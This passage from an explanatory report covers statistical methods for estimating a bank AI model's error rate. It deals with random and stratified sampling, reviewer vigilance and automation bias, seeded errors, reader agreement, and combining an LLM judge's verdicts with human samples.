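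The formula also assumes that the bank already knows its usual error rate. If it has to estimate the rate both before and after a change of model, it needs many more answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the number at about 3,679 on each side to distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.5%, with the same 5% and 80%. Pinterest can detect much smaller week-to-week changes, of 5% to 6.5% of the usual level, but it labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area, mostly with a language model.

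### What makes a sample "defined"

All these calculations assume a random sample from a known collection of outputs. Before anyone reads an answer, the bank has to decide which list to draw from, what counts as one item, how to select items at random and who controls the draw.

The list should include every answer the bank wants to draw conclusions about. If the program leaves out conversations that ended with a human agent, the bank will learn nothing about them from the sample. The bank must also decide whether to include drafts that the second model blocked. A sample that includes them measures the assistant's error rate, 0.5%, while a sample that excludes them measures the rate among the answers customers received, about 0.1%.

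Test questions cannot replace this list. Kaur compared two public sets of adversarial test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored more than three times as high against each other as against the real queries. Finding no errors on test questions limits the error rate only for similar questions, so the limit applies to customers only if someone can show that they ask similar things.

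The item being counted could be an answer, a whole conversation or, for an agent that takes actions, a complete run. If 0.5% of answers are wrong and a conversation contains five answers, about 2.5% of conversations contain at least one error, assuming the errors are unrelated. Either figure could be reported as "the error rate". Kaur gives an example from the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model. The company drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. Users receive individual responses, but these numbers don't show what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

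Items from the same conversation also tend to be wrong together, so a version of the formula for a panel's effective votes applies to them:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where m is the number of answers from each conversation and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same conversation. If the bank read 40 conversations of five answers each and ρ was 0.5, its 200 answers would be worth only about 67 independent ones. Kaur makes a similar point about expert testers. Someone who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in the light of the last reply, has run one trial and not a hundred.

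The random rule must give every answer on the list a known, nonzero chance of selection. Customers who write after midnight may ask different questions from the rest, so the first 200 answers after midnight may not represent the whole list, though reading them would be easier to arrange. The builders shouldn't run the draw, and nobody should be able to replace an awkward answer with another. If the program stores its random seed, the number from which it generates its choices, an auditor can repeat the draw and check that it selects the same answers.

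*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code written by language models, used models to decide which studies to include. An engineer who was not an author and couldn't see the models' decisions judged random samples of 322 titles and abstracts, 186 full texts and 139 rows of extracted data. The engineer agreed with the models on 91.4% of the titles and abstracts and 80.1% of the full texts. Of the 322 titles and abstracts, the engineer thought 53 belonged in the review, and the model had excluded two of those. That is a miss rate of 3.8%, but with only 53 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 13%.

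### Reading more of the risky answers

Some answers can have a higher chance of selection than others. In stratified sampling, the bank divides the list into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each.

Customers ask the assistant about 50 times a day what it costs to withdraw cash abroad, and ten of the replies give the old fee. A simple random sample of 200 replies contains, on average, one of these 50. If the bank reserved 20 of its 200 places for this type of question, the chance of including a wrong fee on the first night would rise from 18% to 99.7%. If the bank didn't know which type to suspect, it could read at least ten answers from each of the assistant's 12 types of question, which would give a 92% chance on the first night and leave 80 places free.

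The readers then need to adjust for the uneven selection. They weight each answer by the inverse of its selection probability πᵢ:

estimated error rate = Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If 20 of the 200 places in the sample are reserved for answers about withdrawals, each of those 20 represents 2.5 answers on the list, and each of the other 180 represents about 55.3. Suppose the readers find four wrong answers about withdrawals and one wrong answer among the rest. The raw error rate is 5 in 200, or 2.5%, but the weighted estimate is (4 × 2.5 + 1 × 55.3) / 10,000, or about 0.65%.

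An error rate reported without weighting could be badly wrong. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) describes a sample of 3,000 machine translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, that deliberately included many risky passages. A panel of language models judged that 6.9% of the sample contained major errors, but the weighted estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%. The 500 riskiest passages in the sample had a major-error rate of 28%, against 1.4% to 4.6% in the other strata, so the risk scores were useful for deciding where to look.

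Pinterest varies each item's selection probability continuously, raising it with the item's views and with the risk score an existing model gives it. Dobi and colleagues found that using the risk score raised the share of rule-breaking items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone. If the score becomes less accurate, the estimate gets less precise but stays unbiased, because each item's selection probability is known.

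They also show how a bank could sample high-risk items too heavily. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Almost all the sampled items were then high-risk, so each low-risk item carried a very large weight and a single violation among them could dominate the estimate. Similarly, if a bank tilted its sample too far towards answers about withdrawal fees, one wrong answer about something else could dominate its estimate.

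To detect very rare failures, reviewers almost have to target the outputs most likely to contain them. By the rule of three, ruling out an error rate above one in 100,000 requires checking about 300,000 outputs and finding no errors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that language models' failures are often concentrated in particular inputs. On one type of mathematics problem, about 82% of one model's failures occurred when a certain fraction in the question was 2/7. The researchers used a program that learned where failures were common and sampled more heavily there. It showed that failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate. The program could generate as many of these artificial problems as it needed, whereas the bank can only sample the questions its customers ask.

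### Complaints and doubtful cases

Many organisations already read the answers that customers complain about. These are well worth reading, but the bank can't calculate an error rate from them because it doesn't know what share of errors leads to a complaint. Complaints might double because the assistant got worse or because a newspaper told customers how to complain. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the measured prevalence of harmful content, partly because some people don't report content they were looking for. Voluntary reports of drug side effects from doctors and patients have the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cites regulatory guidance that advises against using such reports to state how common a side effect is.

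Reviewers who read only a model's least confident answers miss the errors it makes confidently. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared programs that detect hate speech on TikTok. When people had labelled the training examples, the programs made 2% to 14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence. When language models had labelled them, the range was 11% to 30% with one labelling model and 21% to 39% with another. Checking only low-confidence cases would therefore miss a larger share of the errors when language models had labelled the training examples.

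Anterior sorts cases for its clinicians by the predicted chance of error, the cost of the medical procedure and past error rates. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues for ranking outputs by how much good a review could do, which depends on the harm an error would cause, whether a person could still prevent that harm and how long the review takes. Its benchmark relied on assumptions about how correctable each type of error was, so it doesn't establish how much a real team would gain. A ranked queue is good for finding errors but can't measure how many remain. The bank could find errors and estimate how many remain by reading all the doubtful answers and a random sample of the others, then weighting each group's results by its share of all answers.

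### Accepting or rejecting a day's answers

Factories have long used small samples to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* defines a plan by two numbers, n and c. The inspector examines n items and rejects the batch if more than c of them are defective. The probability of accepting a batch with a share p of defective items is

P(accept) = Σ from d = 0 to c of [n! / (d!(n − d)!)] · pᵈ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

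The plan's operating characteristic curve plots the probability of acceptance against p. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* calculates the curve for a sample of 52 with up to three defects allowed. The table compares it with a plan for the bank, in which readers accept a day's answers if no more than three of the 200 they read are wrong.

| True error rate | 52 items, up to 3 defects: chance of acceptance | 200 answers, up to 3 errors: chance of acceptance |
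|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 86% |
| 2% | 98.0% | 43% |
| 3% | 93.0% | 15% |
| 5% | 73.9% | 1% |
| 10% | 22.3% | under 0.1% |

At its usual error rate of 0.5%, the bank would accept 98% of days, but it would also accept 86% of days on which the error rate had doubled. The nightly rule gives good protection against a sudden collapse but almost none against a modest decline, which the bank can detect reliably only by combining results from several nights. If managers draw the curve before choosing a plan, they can see this limitation and decide whether to accept it.

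An inspector can choose a plan by fixing two points on the curve, a low defect rate at which the plan should nearly always accept a batch and a high one at which it should nearly always reject it. The equations then give n and c. The bank could do the same, but it would first have to decide how bad a day's outputs must be before it calls anyone in.

Factories can hold a batch back until the inspector has finished, and under some plans they check every item in a rejected batch. The bank's readers see the answers too late to hold them back. Checking the other 9,800 at three minutes each would take 490 hours. After a bad night, the bank would do better to find what the wrong answers have in common, search the log for similar ones and contact those customers.

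### Sampling discarded documents

Lawyers face a problem closer to checking a second model's work. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to hand over relevant documents from a collection of millions. Lawyers use software or search terms to pick out the documents that look relevant, and nobody reads most of the rest. To check for missed documents, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded ones, which they call elusion testing. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

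A search can have a low elusion rate, meaning that few of the documents it discards are relevant, and still miss many of the relevant documents. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, give the example of a million documents of which 100,000 are relevant. The search discards 900,000, and 5% of these are relevant. That is 45,000 documents, so the search found only 55% of the relevant ones. The bank could misjudge its second model in the same way. Only ten of the 9,761 answers that the model passes are wrong, an elusion rate of 0.1%, but those ten are a fifth of all the wrong answers. If the model caught no wrong answers, the elusion rate would still be only 0.5%.

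Ahmadia and colleagues, some of whom work for the document-review company Relativity, also point out that a sample must contain 385 relevant documents to estimate, within five percentage points, the share of relevant documents that a review found. Lawyers often quote 385 as the size of the whole sample, but a random sample has to be much larger to contain that many relevant documents. For the bank, measuring the second model's detection rate this precisely could take 385 wrong answers, which means reading about 77,000 answers, or more than a year of nightly samples.

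A 2023 patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how people can misread such a sample. Deal Genius read 2,397 of the roughly 590,000 documents it had discarded and found two that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. O2COOL then proposed one more search, which turned up 28 relevant documents, none of them in the sample. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro, the court's special master, thought this raised questions about the test's reliability and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search.

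The order was sensible, but the 28 documents are weak evidence against the sample. The sample covered about one in 250 of the discarded documents, so it had an 89% chance of missing all 28. Favro estimated from it that about 530 relevant documents remained, with a 95% interval of about 70 to 2,000, so another 28 would be consistent with the sample. Favro's other objection was stronger, because Deal Genius had included whole mailboxes, possibly with hundreds of thousands of emails from outside the relevant dates, and this made the elusion rate lower than it would have been on a properly defined list.

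## How well do people notice errors that are rare?

Some calculations for the bank's nightly sample assumed that readers notice four in five of the wrong answers they read. The bank hasn't measured this, and the true share could be much lower. Readers also raise false alarms. If they marked 1% of correct answers as wrong, they would raise about two false alarms a night, while the sample contains about one real error. The bank can't treat a reader's verdict as the truth.

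### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the same effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

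Even rarer targets may be harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Wrong withdrawal fees make up 0.1% of the bank's answers, which is below that 0.15% threshold.

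All these experiments used images, and reading is a different task. A reader who checks fees against a price list doesn't have to pick out a shape in a cluttered picture, but may stop opening the list after 150 correct answers in a row. The rarity effect is therefore plausible for text, though these experiments can't show how large it would be.

### Attention over a long watch

People also miss more signals the longer they watch, even if the signals become no rarer. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. Breeden cites a 1984 review in which Raja Parasuraman found a steeper decline under heavy workloads and recommended breaks or automation.

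These results apply better to someone watching live conversations scroll past than to someone reading a sample. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in such experiments were fleeting, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The bank's answers also stay on the screen, so a reader whose mind has wandered can reread them.

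### Deference to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions were made up by the researchers, so the rates may differ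 for a real product.

Wrong advice also lowers performance on written cases. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The half who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. No group worked without advice, so some of that gap could come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

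### How people do on text that models wrote

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors each handled 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that the doctors failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one doctor corrected all four. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025).

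Rarity can't explain this result, because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Trust may explain it instead, since 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. The bank's readers might do better, because they only have to look for errors, while the doctors also had to answer patients.

Other medical evidence is more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, which described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. A single error is very little evidence, though. *For the record* reports that human review of speech-recognition notes cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. The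 bank's readers face this difficulty when the assistant explains a payment holiday accurately but doesn't mention the specialist team.

In programming, people's confidence is a poor guide to how well they have checked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, also found that people missed small but consequential errors in agents' work. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

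Telling people to be careful may not help much either. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), programmers looked longer at long or complex code when it was labelled as written by a language model, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough review. People had written all the code, so only the label could explain the extra time.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. This count doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many fabrications lawyers removed before filing. Made-up cases are also among the easier errors to check. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries and misread cases were harder to detect. One described AI tools that cite a real case for a principle the case doesn't support.

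### Should readers see a model's verdict?

A second model could explain each answer to the bank's readers and save them time. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested this with facts that a model had supposedly extracted from science articles, of which 30% were wrong. One group checked the facts against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against a model's explanation. People given the paragraphs were faster than those given the full article and about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but their readers were less likely to detect errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so its explanations were more a defence of the answer than a review of it. A model asked for objections might do less harm.

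*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when people checked the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini model. People relied too much on the checking model when they saw its verdict, confidence and reasoning, but not when they saw only search results and quoted evidence. As they improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading assistance made them less accurate.

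A model's comments can also draw attention to the wrong problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert programmers who saw a model's review found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

Two studies are more favourable to showing the verdict. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts scored teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI's scores and reasons, including 26 planted wrong scores. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. Their agreement ratings separated planted scores from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.77, well above guessing but far from reliable. Seeing the sound scores also reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. This gain may be overstated because the researcher who set the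 reference scores had read the AI's comments.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases. Some of the doctors also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of how far to trust each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues, the trial can't show which one helped.

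A bank could reasonably show such warnings to agents who are fixing flagged answers. The nightly readers should not see them, because the bank needs their independent verdicts to find out what the second model misses. The readers would still see the assistant's confident answer, so they could work out the fee from the price list before reading it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it.

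### Breeden's case against human monitoring

Breeden argues that the rarity of errors, declining attention and automation bias together make people unfit to monitor generative AI at high volume. He calls reliance on human monitors "one of the great fallacies" in discussions of its oversight. His shorter article, *Model Risk Management for Large Language Models in Financial Services*, describes human oversight alone as "inadequate" for high-volume financial uses. He proposes that people read only the messages that fail a model's assertion check. Breeden heads a company that sells model-risk analytics, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. His evidence comes from other researchers, but most of it concerns airport screening, factory inspection, driving and similar tasks rather than reading text.

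Screening makes errors less rare for the person who reviews the flagged answers. About one in six of the answers that the bank's second model flags is wrong, compared with one in 200 of all answers. If the rarity effect applies to text, reviewers should notice a larger share of the errors among the flagged answers. But knowing that a model flagged these answers may lead them to agree with its false alarms. Nobody reads the other 9,761 answers, which include any errors that the assistant and the second model share.

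Reading a small sample on a schedule is a different task from watching everything. Five readers can check the bank's nightly sample of 200 answers in two hours, at 40 answers each and three minutes an answer. They can work in half-hour sessions and reread answers. The evidence for short sessions comes mainly from watch-keeping experiments like Mackworth's, but the bank loses almost nothing by adding breaks. Readers also can't defer to the second model's verdicts if they can't see them.

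A missed error also matters less in a sample. A reviewer who is supposed to stop bad answers but misses 30% of them lets those answers reach customers. If the sample readers miss 30%, the bank only underestimates the error rate, and it can correct the estimate if it knows what share they miss.

Breeden's objection still has force when errors are rare. Each of the five readers would see a wrong answer only about once every five nights, which is hardly often enough to keep them expecting errors.

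### Seeded errors

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports also show screeners fake ones. Becker and colleagues describe a system, compulsory in many countries, that inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was fake, and in the US those whose monthly scores fall too low must retrain.

Becker and colleagues tested whether such seeds also help people find real targets. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among 24 similar letters. They found 68.0% of the targets in an ordinary session and 75.6%, not counting the seeds, in a session that also included seeded displays with feedback. False alarms did not rise significantly. A further experiment suggested that the seeds worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the gain.

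In another of their experiments, the seeds never included one kind of target, and detection of that kind did not improve. A bank that seeds only wrong fees may therefore train its readers to look only for wrong fees. It should also seed omissions, misread policies and answers that leave out a condition, preferably based on real errors it has confirmed.

Other results on seeding are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into a screening task did no better than having two people screen every image.

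Seeding is worth doing even if it doesn't help readers catch more errors, because it measures what share they catch. Suppose a program adds ten answers with deliberate errors to each night's 200. About 11 of the 210 answers, or 5%, will then be wrong, and the extra reading takes half an hour. After 20 nights, the readers have seen 200 seeded errors. If they caught 150, their detection rate on seeds is 75%, give or take six percentage points. If they also found errors in 0.3% of the real answers, with no false alarms, the corrected error rate is 0.3% / 0.75, or 0.4%. This correction is too small if the seeds are easier to spot than real errors, which is likely when someone invents them in a hurry.

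### When two readers disagree

The bank can also have two people read the same answers separately. Suppose they read 200 answers and mark them as follows.

| | Second reader: wrong | Second reader: right |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: wrong | 2 | 2 |
| First reader: right | 2 | 194 |

They agree on 196 of the 200, or 98%, which looks excellent. But each reader marks only four answers as wrong, so they would agree on most answers even if they chose those four at random. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

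κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reader marks 2% of answers as wrong and 98% as right, so chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.08%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Dong and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which also works with more than two raters and with scores on a scale.

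Careful readers can have a low kappa because they disagree about what counts as a material error. If an answer about card charges omits the fee for cash withdrawals, one reader may consider it materially wrong and the other merely brief. The bank then needs a clearer definition rather than better readers. Kappa can also be high when both readers are wrong, for example because both are using the old fee sheet.

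The bank can ask a third person to settle disagreements. Suppose each reader misses 30 of every 100 wrong answers, and both miss the same 13 because some errors are hard for everyone. They both catch 53 and disagree about the other 34. If the third person judges 80% of those correctly, the three catch about 80, compared with 70 for one reader. But this more than doubles the work, and a single reader who used the extra time to check twice as many answers would find more errors in total. The bank should therefore have two people read only part of its sample, perhaps 40 answers a night, to measure how often they agree and to improve its definitions.

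The evidence for double reading is also mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two searchers reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it didn't. Jain and colleagues found that single readers judged 75.1% of sentences correctly, while majority votes among an average of five or six readers were correct for 80.6%.

### When the system knows more than its readers

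The checking model in the same study judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, more than either the single readers or their majority vote. Jain and colleagues recruited the readers online without selecting them for skill at checking facts, and specialists might have done better. The readers were still more accurate than the model on the sentences where the model's confidence was lowest.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors used an AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved their diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. If a reviewer is less accurate than the system and overrules it whenever the two disagree, the review will make the answers worse.

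In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen recommends testing whether an output works where possible, for example by running a program instead of asking someone whether it looks right. The bank's readers could similarly enter a customer's loan details into the bank's calculator and compare the result with the assistant's figure. Huyen notes that other outputs take much more work to check, such as a coherent summary of a book, which the reviewer may have to compare with the book.

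The bank's readers have an advantage over those in Jain and colleagues' study because the bank sets its own fees and policies. They can check most answers against the current document without knowing more than the assistant. When a reader marks an answer as wrong, a second person should check it against that document before anyone counts the error or asks the builders to change the system.

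## How can a model's verdicts and a human sample be combined?

The bank's second model judges all 10,000 drafts a day, while the complaints readers judge only 200. Most of the model's flags are false alarms. Several statistical methods can combine the two sets of verdicts into one estimate of the error rate, but when errors are as rare as the assistant's, some of these methods give a worse estimate than the readers' verdicts alone. Every method that uses the readers' verdicts treats them as correct, so the bank still has to correct for the errors the readers miss, for example by using seeded errors.

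### From flag rate to error rate

The second model flags 239 of the 10,000 drafts, or 2.39%. Reporting this as the error rate would overstate the true rate nearly fivefold. If errors were common, the flag rate would be too low instead, and at a true error rate of 30%, the same model would flag only 25.4% of drafts.

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. The correction is the formula for Pinterest's measured rate, solved for the true error rate:

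error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the second model, this is (2.39% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or 0.5%.

The bank needs both of the model's rates to use the formula, and the false-alarm rate matters far more. Suppose it tries a cheaper model that detects 70% of wrong answers and flags 5% of correct ones. If 0.5% of drafts are wrong, this model would flag 5.325% of all drafts, and the formula would recover the 0.5%. If the bank wrongly believed that the detection rate was 60%, its estimate would be 0.59%, which is still useful. But if the false-alarm rate is really 5.2%, the same flag rate implies an error rate of only 0.19%.

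The result is so sensitive because more than nine in ten of the cheaper model's flags are false alarms. To estimate the error rate from these flags to within 0.1 percentage points, the bank would have to know the false-alarm rate to within about 0.065 points. People would have to read about 430,000 correct answers to measure it that well, or about 120,000 for the better second model. They could estimate the error rate directly with the same precision by reading 19,100 answers.

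The number of false alarms also varies by chance from day to day. Even if the bank knew both rates exactly, the cheaper model would flag fewer than 5% of drafts on about one day in 14, and the formula would then give a negative error rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected figure that allows for uncertainty in the flag rate and in the judge's two error rates. In simulations with a judge that passed 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones, their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected figure almost never did, except at a few levels of accuracy where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancelled out.

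They also worked out when an organisation would do better to use the same human labels to count errors directly, without the judge. If a system has a 0.5% error rate and the judge is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers, the judge must be right at least 99.5% of the time to meet their condition for being useful. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

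### Correcting the model with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the judge's two rates separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have many machine predictions and few reliable measurements. It builds on older survey-sampling methods. The bank could apply it to a month's 300,000 drafts as follows.

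1. People judge a random 6,000 drafts without seeing the model's verdicts. They find 33 wrong, or 0.55%.
2. The second model judges every draft. It flags 2.39% of the 294,000 that nobody read.
3. The bank looks up the model's verdicts on the 6,000 that people did read. The model flagged 150 of them, or 2.5%, so it overstated the error rate by 1.95 percentage points.
4. The bank subtracts this overstatement from the flag rate on the unread drafts, which gives 2.39% − 1.95%, or 0.44%.

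The method has no systematic bias, however bad the model is, provided that the drafts people read are a random sample. But a bad model makes it imprecise. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²_d / n + σ²_m / N)

where n is the number of drafts people read and N is the number they didn't. Verdicts count as 1 for wrong and 0 for right. σ²_m is the variance of the model's verdicts, and σ²_d is the variance of the difference between the model's verdict and the reader's on the same draft. Without the model, the margin would be 1.96 × √(σ²_y / n), where σ²_y is the variance of the readers' verdicts. When N is large, the model therefore narrows the interval only if σ²_d is smaller than σ²_y.

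At the bank, the variance of the difference between the model's verdicts and the readers' (σ²_d) is about four times the variance of the readers' verdicts alone, because the model gives the wrong verdict on 209 drafts a day and only 50 drafts are wrong. Prediction-powered inference would give the bank a margin of error of ±0.37 percentage points, compared with ±0.18 if it used only the readers' verdicts.

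*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the model gets:

estimate = readers' error rate + λ × (flag rate on unread drafts − flag rate on read drafts)

With λ at 1, this is the original method, and with λ at 0 it makes no use of the model's verdicts. The best value is roughly the covariance between the readers' verdicts and the model's, divided by the variance of the model's. For the second model it is about 0.16. The readers' sample happened to contain slightly more flagged drafts than usual, so the formula lowers their estimate from 0.55% to 0.53%. The margin narrows from ±0.18 to ±0.17, about the margin the readers would get alone by reading 6,900 drafts instead of 6,000.

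The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the two sets of verdicts. If the model has judged far more drafts than people have, the tuned method makes each human reading as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) readings without the model. The table shows what 100 human readings would be worth with different judges.

| Error rate | Judge's detection rate | Judge's false-alarm rate | Worth of 100 readings, original method | Worth of 100 readings, tuned method |
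|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70% | 5% | 10 | 104 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 2% | 24 | 115 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 0.1% | 249 | 277 |
| 20% | 80% | 2% | 289 | 304 |

A judge that barely helps the bank would therefore be very useful for a system that is wrong a fifth of the time. While errors are rare, the bank would gain most from reducing false alarms, for instance by having an ordinary program compare fees with the price list.

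Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on votes between pairs of chatbots, with human labels for a tenth of the votes. The 90% intervals for one chatbot's share of the votes were an almost useless 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction, 35 to 44 with the original prediction-powered method and 27 to 30 with the tuned one. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 human labels, but by the usual formula those labels alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges were poor at predicting people's votes, so their verdicts probably added very little.

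The bank should make these calculations monthly rather than nightly. On many nights the readers find no wrong answers, so the bank cannot estimate λ. The margin formulas also assume a reasonable number of errors.

### Why a weak judge can at most halve the reading

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the second model is no more accurate than the system it judges, its verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it gives and whatever statistical method combines them with the labels.

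The proof applies when every verdict is either right or wrong and people label a uniform random sample. The judge must also agree with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right. The limit then holds for every unbiased estimation method that uses only the verdicts and does not model how they depend on the questions.

The bank's numbers show where the factor of two comes from. The judge's mistakes are its misses and false alarms, while the assistant's mistakes are the wrong answers the judge misses and those it detects. Misses count in both totals, so if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the assistant, it must raise at least as many false alarms as detections, and at least half of its flags are false.

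In the best case within this limit, the judge would flag all 50 wrong answers and 50 correct ones. All the errors would then be in a group of 100, but half of that group would be wrong, and an even split is the hardest to estimate from a sample. Averaged over all 10,000 drafts, the variance within the flagged group would be 1% × 0.25, or 0.0025, compared with about 0.005 for the readers' verdicts without the judge. The judge would therefore halve the variance, so people would need half as many labels for the same precision.

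The second model is much further from this best case, with 199 false alarms to 40 detections. With its verdicts, 100 human readings are worth only as much as 115 without them. It agrees with the truth on 97.9% of drafts, but a model that passed every draft would agree on 99.5% and give the bank no information. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that a high agreement rate guarantees neither low bias nor any saving in labels.

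In their experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express its degree of confidence helped somewhat. The models tested are old, but the theorem depends only on the relative accuracy of judge and system, so the limit still applies to a new judge that makes as many mistakes as the new system it judges.

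If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with a fifth as many mistakes could in principle reduce the human reading by up to a factor of ten. Such a judge is most plausible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The bank may be able to get one for checking fees, where the judge needs only the current price list, but probably not for deciding whether an answer should have mentioned the specialist team for customers in difficulty.

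### Reading more of the flagged answers

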